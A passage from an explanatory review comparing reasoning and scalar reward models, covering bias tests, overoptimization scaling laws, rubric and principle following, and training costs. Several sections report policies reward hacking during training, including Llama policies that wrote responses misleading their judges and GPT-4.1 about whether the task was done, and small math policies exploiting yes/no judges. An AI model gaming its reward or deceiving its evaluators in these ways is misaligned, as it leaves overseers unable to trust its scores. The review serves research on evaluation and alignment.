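Thinking did not help the 0.6B model, which was too weak for the task and stayed below 50% on both Chat-Hard and Safety. On Safety, a written rubric worked better than thinking for the two larger models, perhaps because judging safety depends on knowing which policy to apply. The 4B model scored 95.3% with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking.

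For the bias tests, Jayarao and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from RewardBench. They swapped the order of the responses, or added one of these statements:

- 90% of people prefer one of the responses.
- One response comes from Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert.
- The author belongs to a particular group, defined for example by gender, race or health.
- The author does something irrelevant, such as volunteering at an animal shelter.

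In a separate test, another model made the worse response longer. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that the 4B model kept. The last column leaves out RewardBench's Reasoning category (math and code).

| Cue | Without thinking | With thinking | Change outside Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 83.4 | 91.3 | +3.9 |
| Popularity | 86.6 | 91.8 | +3.3 |
| Author's identity | 91.2 | 93.2 | −0.6 |
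| Author's group | 87.8 | 93.2 | +3.3 |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.2 | 93.8 | +2.0 |
| Added length | 73.9 | 83.5 | +12.4 |

Thinking made the judge more consistent under every cue on average, but much of the improvement came from math and code, where the judge can work out the answer. Outside math and code, thinking did not help against claims about the author's identity. On Chat-Hard, the share of verdicts that stayed the same under such claims fell from 85.7% without thinking to 83.7% with it.

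Consistency with the irrelevant detail serves as a baseline, because any change to a prompt can change a close verdict. With the popularity claim, consistency was 2.6 points below this baseline without thinking and 2.0 points below it with thinking. Thinking therefore seems to have made the judge more consistent in general without making it much less responsive to majority opinion in particular. The result for added length is better evidence of resistance to a specific cue, because the gain on Chat-Hard was so large.

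Both modes give their verdicts as text, so the study doesn't show how a scalar model would compare. But the order of the responses can't affect a scalar model, so when reasoning makes a judge less sensitive to order, it only reduces a weakness that pairwise judging introduces.

### Fluent reasoning in the response

A response that shows its reasoning gives a judge more to check, but it can also be more persuasive. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, of which it got 23.2% right. Ten judges then marked each answer right or wrong, once from the answer alone and once with Qwen's reasoning as well. The judges gave their verdicts directly, without writing any reasoning themselves. These percentages follow from the published figures:

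| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | With reasoning shown | Right answers rejected, answer only | With reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 16 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 58 | 74 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 11 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 9 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 9 | 44 |

The reasoning swayed the weaker judges even when it led to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught many more errors, but they also became too strict, and Claude rejected almost half of the right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning instead, every judge approved more answers after reading the reasoning.

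To see what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. GPT-4o's approval rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Making one of the opening statements false lowered the rate to 13.4%, but making all four false raised it to 23.4%. The judge evidently reacted to the interruption, but its approval rate did not fall in proportion to the number of errors.

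These judges didn't reason before their verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether writing a rationale would have protected them. Reasoning doesn't reliably protect judges even in much simpler cases. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that generative judges sometimes approved near-empty responses, and that prompting them to reason did not reliably prevent this, though targeted training greatly reduced it.

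## What happens when a language model is trained against each kind?

In the tests described so far, reward models judge a fixed set of responses. During training, their verdicts change the responses the policy writes, so a rare mistake can become common. Suppose one in a thousand of the policy's responses is of a kind the reward model overrates. A training step with 1,024 or more responses will usually include at least one. If it scores higher than the other seven responses to the same prompt, and those seven are tied, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65, however small the difference in score.

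Benchmarks can't show how training a language model against a reward model will turn out, because they contain other models' responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model in training scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so accuracy measured on anything else may mislead. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores are a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but a poorer guide to how a policy turns out after reinforcement learning. It calls benchmark accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training.

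### The proxy and the gold standard

Measuring reward hacking requires a separate judgment of the policy's responses at every stage of training, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold standard. All of these reward models were scalar.

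The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. The simplest way to optimize is to sample *n* responses and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method, the gold score follows

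$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α reflects the early gains and β the damage from going too far. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gold score peaks when the proxy chooses among about 6 responses. With about 150 to choose from, it is back where it started. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets, but the score still rises and then falls.

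Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the study found no explicit law for the amount of data. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping training early.

The fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy makes systematic errors on the responses that training pushes the policy toward. Simple random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy's score would be real, and the gold score would never drop.

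### The same test for reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare judges that reason with judges that don't. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 164,000 responses to a broad mix of user requests, reasoning at length before giving each a whole-number score from 0 to 9. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

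The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's rationales and scores, then were trained using GRPO with a reward that decreased with the squared error. GRPO mainly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The two kinds of judge scored similarly on Krippendorff's alpha, the usual measure. Alpha is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it weights large differences between scores more heavily than small ones. The 14B non-reasoning judge reached 87.8, the 4B reasoning judge 85.9 and the 8B reasoning judge 89.3.

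Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly all the policies eventually got close to the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. But every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking, with its score from the gold standard falling as its training score rose. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall and raised the peak before it. Adding a KL penalty at four strengths when training the Llama policy against the 14B judge didn't prevent the reward hacking.

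The policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving by the gold standard, on both new and training prompts. Their gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### What the gold standard was rewarding

That late acceleration came from misleading the judge. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. Every one failed to do what the user had asked and contained text that misled the judge about the task and about the quality of the response.

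The gold standard gave such responses high scores. The judging prompt already included a warning to give very low scores to responses crafted to win high ones. The team rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which a language model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8B Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on harder, more technical prompts. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark, which the team attributes to differences in the starting models.

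Neither kind of judge prevented reward hacking. Policies trained without reasoning judges learned to write responses that their own judge overrated but the gold standard scored low. The Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge learned to write responses that its own judge, the gold standard and GPT-4.1 all overrated. Gao and colleagues' design treats the gold standard as correct by definition, so a rising gold score counts as success. Only reading the responses revealed the Llama policy's reward hacking. Some of the slow improvement in the first several hundred steps may have been genuine, but the detailed inspection covered a policy trained for 1,100 steps, and no human raters scored the earlier versions.

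The result also weakens some of the earlier evidence, because the Nvidia team evaluated its reward models by training policies against them and scoring those policies on Arena Hard, which also uses a language model as the judge.

### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the gold scores rose. For each main variant, the table gives the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b and what happened to the policies' gold scores.

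| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| No reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning without copied rationales, 4B | 85.1 | Hacked, as without reasoning |
| Reasoning without copied rationales, 8B | 86.0 | Hacked, as without reasoning |
| Short copied rationales, 8B | 79.9 | Hacked more than with medium ones |
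| Medium copied rationales, 8B | 86.0 | Better, but below long ones on average |
| Long copied rationales, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Long copied rationales, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold standard doesn't predict the outcome of training against it. Three of the reasoning judges have agreement of about 86, but training against one led to ordinary reward hacking, another to intermediate results, and the third to steadily rising gold scores. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard slightly better than any reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it still hacked the reward.

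Unlike the other judges, the most successful ones had copied gpt-oss-120b's long rationales. The judges without copied rationales had outcome-only training, meaning reinforcement learning on the score alone, and their reasoning gave no protection against reward hacking. The original Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without any special training, gave no protection either. It soon gave the policies higher scores, but they improved only a little by the gold standard.

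The rubrics were lists of criteria that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt. They raised the original 14B model's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only two points after fine-tuning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same weakness in a policy's training on medical questions with rubric-based rewards. The policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising, to 72%. Having a list of criteria evidently doesn't ensure that a judge applies them well to a response designed to look as if it meets them.

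The short, medium and long rationales averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Their effect is hard to attribute to length alone, because the judge with short rationales had only 125,000 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for the others, and was less accurate. Copying long rationales was not always enough either. Policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge that had learned from them reached a higher peak than policies trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but then got worse.

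Pairwise judging gave the same pattern. An 8B reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of comparisons, and a non-reasoning one on 90.0%. Measured against the gold standard, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge was hacking severely. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well, but Liu and colleagues found that it too produced deceptive responses. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2 and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both.

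### Did the judges inherit a blind spot?

These results may mean that the copied rationales passed on gpt-oss-120b's errors along with its criteria. The gold score can rise because the responses get better or because the policy finds responses that both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b overrate. If the training judge makes errors that gpt-oss-120b does not, the policy can learn to produce responses that only the training judge overrates, and the gold score then falls. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably shares more of its errors, so the two are likely to overrate the same responses. This would explain why only the policies trained against judges with copied rationales were so good at getting inflated scores from gpt-oss-120b.

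Other research makes this inheritance plausible. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges trained on a stronger model's judgments favor that model's responses, regardless of quality. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on another model's output retain detectable traces of it, and warns that agreement between such models may not be independent.

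But GPT-4.1 supplied none of the rationales, and the responses fooled it too, so the blind spot may be common to many language models. In that case, copying good rationales could have removed the judge's weaknesses that were easier to exploit and left only those it shared with stronger models. The timing also fits this explanation. Policies took longer to get high scores from the judge with medium rationales than from the one with short rationales, and their scores from the judges with long rationales rose rapidly only after 700 steps or more.

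Scoring the deceptive responses with judges that never saw the copied rationales would help separate the two explanations. If the rationales created the blind spot, these judges should give the responses low scores. If the blind spot is common to language models, they should be deceived too, and the policies trained against them just found an easier exploit first. Liu and colleagues don't report this test. Until someone runs it, inheritance is a reasonable hypothesis about gpt-oss-120b, but it can't be the whole explanation.

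### A contrary result in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that policies usually turned out better when trained against judges that did not reason. They studied short stories, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies with 0.6 to 8 billion. Their gold standard was a 32B model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with the story that got more votes labeled as the better one. This model agreed with the vote-based labels on 79% of held-out pairs, and it then labeled further pairs for training the smaller judges.

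At each training step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the verdicts cancelled out, the team dropped the pair. Otherwise, the team trained the policy on the pair using DPO, the method described earlier for training on better and worse texts.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but models trained against the judges without reasoning reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. The average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the lead was too large for sampling error in the comparisons to explain, though each setting had only one training run per judge.

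More accurate versions of the same judge didn't always train better policies either. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training, and the version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the later version with 82.3%. In another run with a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's score for the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold score fell from 803 to 501.

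This agrees with one of Liu and colleagues' ablations, though it seems to contradict their main result. Raychev's reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning on the verdict, with no rationales from the gold standard to copy. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges trained this way did no better than non-reasoning ones.

The two studies also used different gold standards, and in each study the judges that did best were the ones most like the gold standard. Gpt-oss-120b wrote rationales, and the best judges had learned to write similar ones. Raychev's gold standard gave verdicts without reasons, and the best judges came from the same model family and had learned to do the same. Raychev and colleagues mention that this resemblance could explain their result, and they had a different model compare the best stories from two of the settings. It showed no clear preference, choosing the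 stories from the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases. High scores also didn't guarantee variety, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the policy trained without a reasoning judge began with the same line.

### Checks that don't depend on another judge

Math avoids the problem of an unreliable gold standard, because the right answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school math problems, with a reward based on whether a judge thought the final answer was correct. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" with no reasoning and didn't see the right answer. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on 200 new problems, before and after 150 steps:

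| Judge | Answers accepted by the judge | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

More accurate judges were harder to deceive, but none of the 12 combinations of judge and policy raised average accuracy by more than four points. With the right answers as the reward, a 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so its lack of progress under the judges wasn't just a matter of short training. (The 0.5B policy made no clear progress even with the right answers.)

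One solution that the 7B judge accepted gets every step right until the last, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41. Because such answers are objectively right or wrong, the experiment confirms that policies exploit direct-score judges. A judge that wrote out the sum would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, but Wang tested no reasoning judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would help.

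For writing, the evidence in favor of reasoning comes from less controlled comparisons. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy with a scalar reward model and another with a pairwise model that writes principles and a critique before its scores. They report that the second policy improved steadily and resisted reward hacking better. They write that a typical failure of policies trained with scalar models is to append long explanations of how well the response meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues found a similar but more severe failure with a reasoning judge. The two *Writing-Zero* runs used different training algorithms, and only the pairwise model saw responses side by side, so the critique may not explain the whole difference.

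In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) also trained a story-writing policy with a reasoning reward model, which learned from rationales by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the choices of professional screenwriters. They report that the policy wrote better stories than strong baselines, and their comparison includes a policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model. But they also changed how the training weighted different examples. In the LatentRM experiment, which controlled the starting model and data more closely, a policy trained with rationales also beat one trained on scalar scores, again with a language model as the judge.

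Reasoning reward models can also differ greatly in how well they train a policy. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8B policy against two generative judges with similar benchmark accuracy, Qwen3-14B and the 32B Reward Reasoning Model. The policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with the Reward Reasoning Model, although its training reward rose steadily in both runs.

None of the controlled comparisons of judges with and without reasoning had people rate the final policies' responses. This is a serious gap, because Liu and colleagues' result shows that a language model can be badly wrong when it evaluates policies. Even a small study in which people rated responses from several stages of training would show whether reasoning judges produce real improvement followed by deception, or little real improvement at all.

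### What the reasoning costs

Running a reasoning judge can take as much computation as training the policy. Liu and colleagues used 32 Nvidia A100 processors to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 processor-hours. Based on the times they give for each stage, training a reasoning judge took roughly another 800 to 1,500 processor-hours.

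Pairwise judging takes even more compute, because the judge compares every response to a prompt with every other. On the same hardware, training with the pairwise reasoning judge took about six times as long as with the pointwise one, so the team didn't run larger pairwise experiments.

Some developers accept these drawbacks. Nvidia trained a reasoning reward model for its Nemotron 3 Nano language model, starting from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), justifies the choice on the grounds that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. It shows that the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, JudgeBench and an internal test rose steadily during training, but all three tests use fixed responses.

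## Do they adapt better when the values to be applied change?

A terse legal definition of armed robbery may be better or worse than a chatty paragraph with examples, depending on whose values apply. Those values can change in three ways. A user can indicate a preference in the prompt, for instance by mentioning that she is drafting court papers. A company can give the reward model a new principle, such as "favor answers a teenager can follow". Or the people whose judgments count can change, say from lawyers to teachers, while the prompt and the instructions stay the same.

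In comparisons so far, reasoning reward models have less of an advantage in adapting to new values than one might expect from their ability to write down the new standard and check each response against it. Direct-score models follow stated preferences about as well, or better, when their training included such preferences. Reasoning does clearly help when a judge has to apply an explicit rule to facts it already has.

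### Why a pooled score might not adapt

A score learned from pooled labels averages over people who want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a terse definition and 40% prefer a chatty one, and nothing in the prompt shows who is asking. Bradley-Terry training then scores the terse definition higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The same gap applies for a group of teachers who would all choose the chatty definition, because the score *r(x, y)* depends only on the prompt *x* and the response *y*.

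Developers can add a written principle *c* to the input, so that the score becomes *r(c, x, y)*. A scalar model is built on a language model, so it can process the principle as well as any judge. But it learns to use the principle only if the training data contain cases where the principle changes which response wins, because otherwise it can fit the labels equally well without *c*.

A generative judge starts with an advantage because its underlying language model has already learned to follow written instructions. Preference training could weaken this ability, because when training uses a single standard and rewards only the final verdict, a judge can ignore the written principle, apply its usual preferences, and still receive full reward.

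### A preference in the prompt

*RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether reward models favor the response that suits a particular user. It has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each one, language models wrote four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each describing a situation that suits only one of the responses, without naming the style. For example, in one prompt about armed robbery the user wants a definition for legal documentation, while in another the user wants to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, for a total of 13,164 prompts.

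In this design, each response is the right one for exactly one of the four situations. A model that always ranked the responses in the same order would therefore do no better than chance, getting exactly 50% of pairs right and picking the best of the four responses 25% of the time.

The table shows results for six of the 24 configurations, in percent. The last column is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt led to the same complete ranking.

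| Model | How it gives its score | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3, 235B | Ranks all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Probability of "YES" | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3, 235B | Writes a number | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Writes a number | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

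The scalar model has the best pairwise accuracy, 20 points above what a model with a fixed taste would achieve, so its score responds to preferences in the prompt. A generative model almost 30 times its size comes very close, but its rankings are far less stable. Some of that instability may come from position bias, because the developers shuffled the four responses before each ranking. A model with that bias could change its ranking even if the wording made no difference to it. Stability alone is also weak evidence that a model follows the preferences, since two implicit reward models kept the same ranking in 56% and 59% of cases with a pairwise accuracy of only about 55%.

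A generative model's accuracy depends heavily on how its score is read out. The same Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gets 43.8% of pairs right when it writes a whole number from 1 to 10, and 58.2% when it ranks all four responses. It gets 61.3% when the score is based on the probability it assigns to the words of the response, and 66.8% when the score is its probability of answering "YES" to whether the response is good. Ties probably explain why the first result is below the 50% expected from guessing, since two responses often get the same whole number and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

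None of this tests explanation, because the generative judges wrote no rationales. According to the appendix, they had to output only "YES" or "NO", a number, or a ranking, or they supplied only word probabilities. (Qwen3-8B can also think before it answers, and the paper doesn't state whether that mode was on.) All of them were general-purpose models not trained as reward models, and their instructions listed relevance, accuracy and helpfulness but didn't mention style or audience. *RMGAP* therefore compares trained scalar models with general-purpose judges that gave no reasons, and a trained reasoning reward model might do better or worse than either.

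### A new principle for the judge

Three projects from 2025 trained reward models that read a written criterion together with the prompt and the response. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, trained a scalar model and a reasoning model. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, trained a reasoning model and one that outputs a single "Yes" or "No". (They call the second one scalar, but it has no linear layer and works like the bare-label design.) Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained only a reasoning model and compared it with existing scalar models. Each team also built a benchmark (accuracy in percent):

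| Benchmark | Best direct-score model | Trained reasoning model | Had the direct-score model trained on stated criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-RewardBench, without ties | 73.7 | 69.7 | Yes |
| PrincipleBench | 91.6 | 83.8 | Yes |
| RABench | 71.4 | 81.9 | No |

The reasoning model does better only when the model it is compared with was not trained to apply stated criteria. This suggests that the training data matter more than the rationale, although each comparison has its own flaws.

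Omni-RewardBench contains 3,725 pairs of responses in text, images, video, audio and 3D. Annotators wrote the criteria for judging them. For example, when a user wants a neighbor's wifi password, one criterion is that the response should strongly discourage unethical behavior. When the models could call a tie, the scalar model scored 65.4% and the reasoning model 60.2%. The reasoning model can't judge audio, but the scalar model still leads on the seven tasks they share, averaging 74.5% to 69.7% without ties. On text alone it leads by 85.8% to 81.8%.

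However, the scalar model was trained on all 317,000 preference pairs and the reasoning model on 10,000, and they started from different base models. The result shows that a scalar model can follow free-form criteria, but not that it follows them better than a reasoning model with the same training would.

Jin and colleagues also isolated the effect of the training data. Most of the 317,000 pairs express general preferences, and about 69,000 come with a stated criterion. Without those 69,000, the scalar model's accuracy on text fell from 85.8% to 62.3%, below the 74.0% that the untrained base model scored when prompted to write critiques and then choose. The model trained only on general preferences therefore followed stated criteria less accurately than the one with no preference training, as one would expect if training on a single standard teaches a model to ignore the criterion.

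Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract short principles, such as "clarity" or "avoidance of repetition", from written human feedback and to note whether the response met each one. Both reward models then learned to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle. On PrincipleBench, the direct-score model did much better at judging relevance (94.9% against 79.7%) and absence of repetition (100% against 82.1%). The reasoning model did better at judging whether the response was in the right language (100% against 87.5%). Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about math and code give too much weight to correctness. Consistent with this, the reasoning model did better on JudgeBench, which tests correctness (81.4% against 76.3%).

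PrincipleBench is a weak test of adaptation, though. A Bradley-Terry model that never saw the principle scored 89.5%, only two points below the top model, because most of the principles describe qualities that nearly everyone wants. JudgeBench provides better evidence that the direct-score model uses its principle. The model scored 76.3% when it received a principle suited to each type of question, but 70.9% when it received "accuracy of information" every time.

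RABench requires more flexibility. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and kept 50 for testing. Ten language models wrote responses intended to follow each principle. Three existing scalar models ranked these responses with 63.0 to 71.4% accuracy, and the new reasoning model, RewardAnything, reached 81.9%.

A version of RewardAnything trained and tested without principles still scored 67.4%. Some of the ten language models write better responses than others, so a judge can reach that score by judging general quality alone. The scalar models scored close to this, which suggests that they made little use of the principles.

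With reasoning switched off, RewardAnything scored 73.9%, eight points lower than with it. That drop probably overstates how much reasoning contributes to its lead, because the model was trained only to judge with a rationale. Yu and colleagues also found that the training method matters. Supervised fine-tuning on the same judgments, instead of GRPO, gave 62.3%, well below the untrained base model's 71.3%. The labels also favor RewardAnything, because the same four language models judged both the training data and the benchmark, although two people checked each benchmark item.

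Applying a new principle without retraining the reward model is attractive in practice. Yu and colleagues wrote one long safety principle: refuse harmful requests firmly, refuse few harmless ones, and offer gentle alternatives instead of blunt rejections. They then trained a policy on 2,000 prompts using only RewardAnything's rewards. The policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before, and GPT-4.1 preferred its writing to that of a policy trained with a Skywork scalar model. But GPT-4.1 was also one of the four models used to produce RewardAnything's training labels.

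Some reasoning reward models offer no such control. Wang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 write their own criteria, which users can't replace. These models' rationales can therefore cite principles that no one outside the model chose.

A detailed enough standard may even make reasoning unnecessary. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small judges with little reasoning gave exam answers the same scores as the most expensive judges when they had a rubric. Without one, scores rose and differed more between judges, and the amount of reasoning began to matter. Nearly all the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric, so the finding may not apply to a principle like "be encouraging", which leaves most of the judgment to the judge.

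### Does the verdict follow the principle?

A reward model can copy a principle into its explanation and still decide by its usual preferences. The most direct test is to reverse the principle, keep the response the same, and see whether the verdict reverses.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 medical conversations to test a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, that answered yes or no to whether a response met a criterion. When they reversed the criterion, the verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

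However, the judge had more general problems. In a separate test, the team kept the criterion and replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of cases. The judge's errors on reversed criteria were also lopsided. For the first set of responses, it answered "no" to both the criterion and its opposite 82.4% of the time. Answering "no" to both may sometimes be right, since a response that never mentions a drug neither recommends it nor advises against it. Because the judge gave only yes or no answers, the experiment shows how a weak direct-score judge fails but doesn't test whether a rationale would help.

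Jin and colleagues come closer to testing judges that explain themselves. They recorded which response a judge preferred without a criterion. Then they supplied the criterion and compared the judge's accuracy when it agreed with that preference and when it required the opposite verdict. Accuracy was 26% lower in the conflicting cases for GPT-4o-mini and 19% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges' initial preferences may have made them less likely to follow the criterion. However, the conflicting cases also include pairs that the judge misread the first time, which would be harder under any criterion.

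The clearest evidence in favor of reasoning comes from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which gave judges an explicit rule. A response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, the judge must answer that the winner is undetermined, even if one is better on more criteria. In one example, only response A is complete and only response B is concise, so neither wins.

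To test how well judges apply the rule, separately from how well they read the responses, Pan and colleagues told them which response was better on each criterion. Six models without reasoning handled every clear case correctly. But when the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Whenever a model kept its choice after the responses swapped places, it had chosen the response with more criteria in its favor, even though the rule forbade deciding that way.

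With reasoning on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. They also got all the clear cases right, so they weren't just calling everything undetermined. With reasoning off, the same experiment produced 376 stable choices that followed the forbidden majority. The reasoning runs had larger token budgets, but a gap this wide is strong evidence that working through a rule helps a model obey it.

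The benefit shrinks when the judge has to assess the responses itself. Pan and colleagues tested judges on real responses for which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. Under the same explicit rule, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and two open models did so in 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. A judge can apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if it fails to detect a conflict that people see.

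Reasoning also can't recover a priority that nobody stated. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts where the rubric didn't specify how to trade one criterion against another, GPT-6.1-sol chose a winner without stating the extra assumption this required. These cases count against the advantage that Mahan and colleagues expected when values conflict, since the model settled them by a value of its own.

A judge's verdict can change even when the values it applies stay the same. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "poor", but kept the criteria the same. They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. In 34 of the 35 combinations, reversing the scale caused more disagreement than the judge already had with itself on an unchanged scale.

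The size of the effect varied a lot. When rating summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time on the normal scale but matched it only 80.8% on the reversed one. For gpt-5.4, a reasoning model, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reasoning may have helped, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria it assesses at the same time.

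### When different people judge

Few of these experiments change whose judgments count. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria for Omni-RewardBench and judged the pairs. Language models labeled RABench and did most of the work of building *RMGAP*. A model could do well on all three without any information about how groups of people differ.

Pan and colleagues show why this case is harder, using human ratings and no language model. In the MultiPref dataset, several people scored the same responses on separate criteria and also gave an overall preference. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to each person's own scores, the result disagreed with that person's overall preference in only 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When they used the average of the other raters' scores instead, disagreement rose to 28.8%. Using just one other rater's scores raised it by about as much, so averaging wasn't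 the cause.

The criteria and the rule were the same throughout, but people scored the responses differently. Two people can both value clarity and disagree about which answer is clear. A judge can learn from a written principle what a group values, but not how its members would apply it. A rationale might show how the judge interprets the principle, so that someone could object, but it can't show how the group would interpret it. Either kind of reward model would need examples of the group's judgments to learn that.

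The usual ways of cleaning preference data remove many such examples. Wang and colleagues kept a principle only if every annotator who reviewed the response had given a similar one, which cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. They wanted to protect the model from one person's idiosyncrasies, but this filter also leaves it little chance to learn where groups disagree.

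## Does the rationale state the real basis of the verdict?

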